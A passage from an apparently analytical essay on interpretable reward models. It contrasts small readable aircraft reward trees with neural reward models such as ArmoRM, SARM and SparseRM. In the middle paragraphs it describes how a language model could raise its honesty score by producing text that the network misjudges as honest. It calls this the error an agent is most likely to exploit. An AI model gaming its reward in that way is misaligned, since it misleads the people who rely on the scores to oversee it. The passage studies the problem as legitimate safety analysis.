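Nadaf made this comparison on only three pairs per model. Early layers are also bound to matter, because everything after them depends on their output. Still, the comparison suggests that the largest terms in the final sum may not be the reason for a score.

The aircraft trees, with about 20 leaves, don't have this problem. Their inputs are measurements such as altitude, and an agent can raise its altitude reading only by climbing. A language model can raise its honesty score by being honest or by writing text that the network wrongly scores as honest. The weight on honesty is the same in both cases, so a reader of the final layer can't tell them apart. The reader can spot a missing concept or a bad weight, such as a large reward for verbosity, but not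 whether the network has learned the wrong version of a concept, which is the error that an agent is most likely to exploit.

The aircraft experiments with reward trees measured how much worse an agent performs when its entire reward must be small enough to read, whereas SARM and SparseRM tested whether a large network loses accuracy when its judgement must pass through a layer of sparse features. The loss was close to zero, but the network still used billions of unreadable weights to interpret the text, so these results don't show that any short set of rules could judge answers nearly as well.

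The difference matters most for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. With the Chase tree, a reader can work out on paper what reward an aircraft would get at altitude 49, even if no recorded flight went there. To find an answer's honesty score in ArmoRM, a reader has to write the answer and run the network, even when the 19 weights for the prompt are known.
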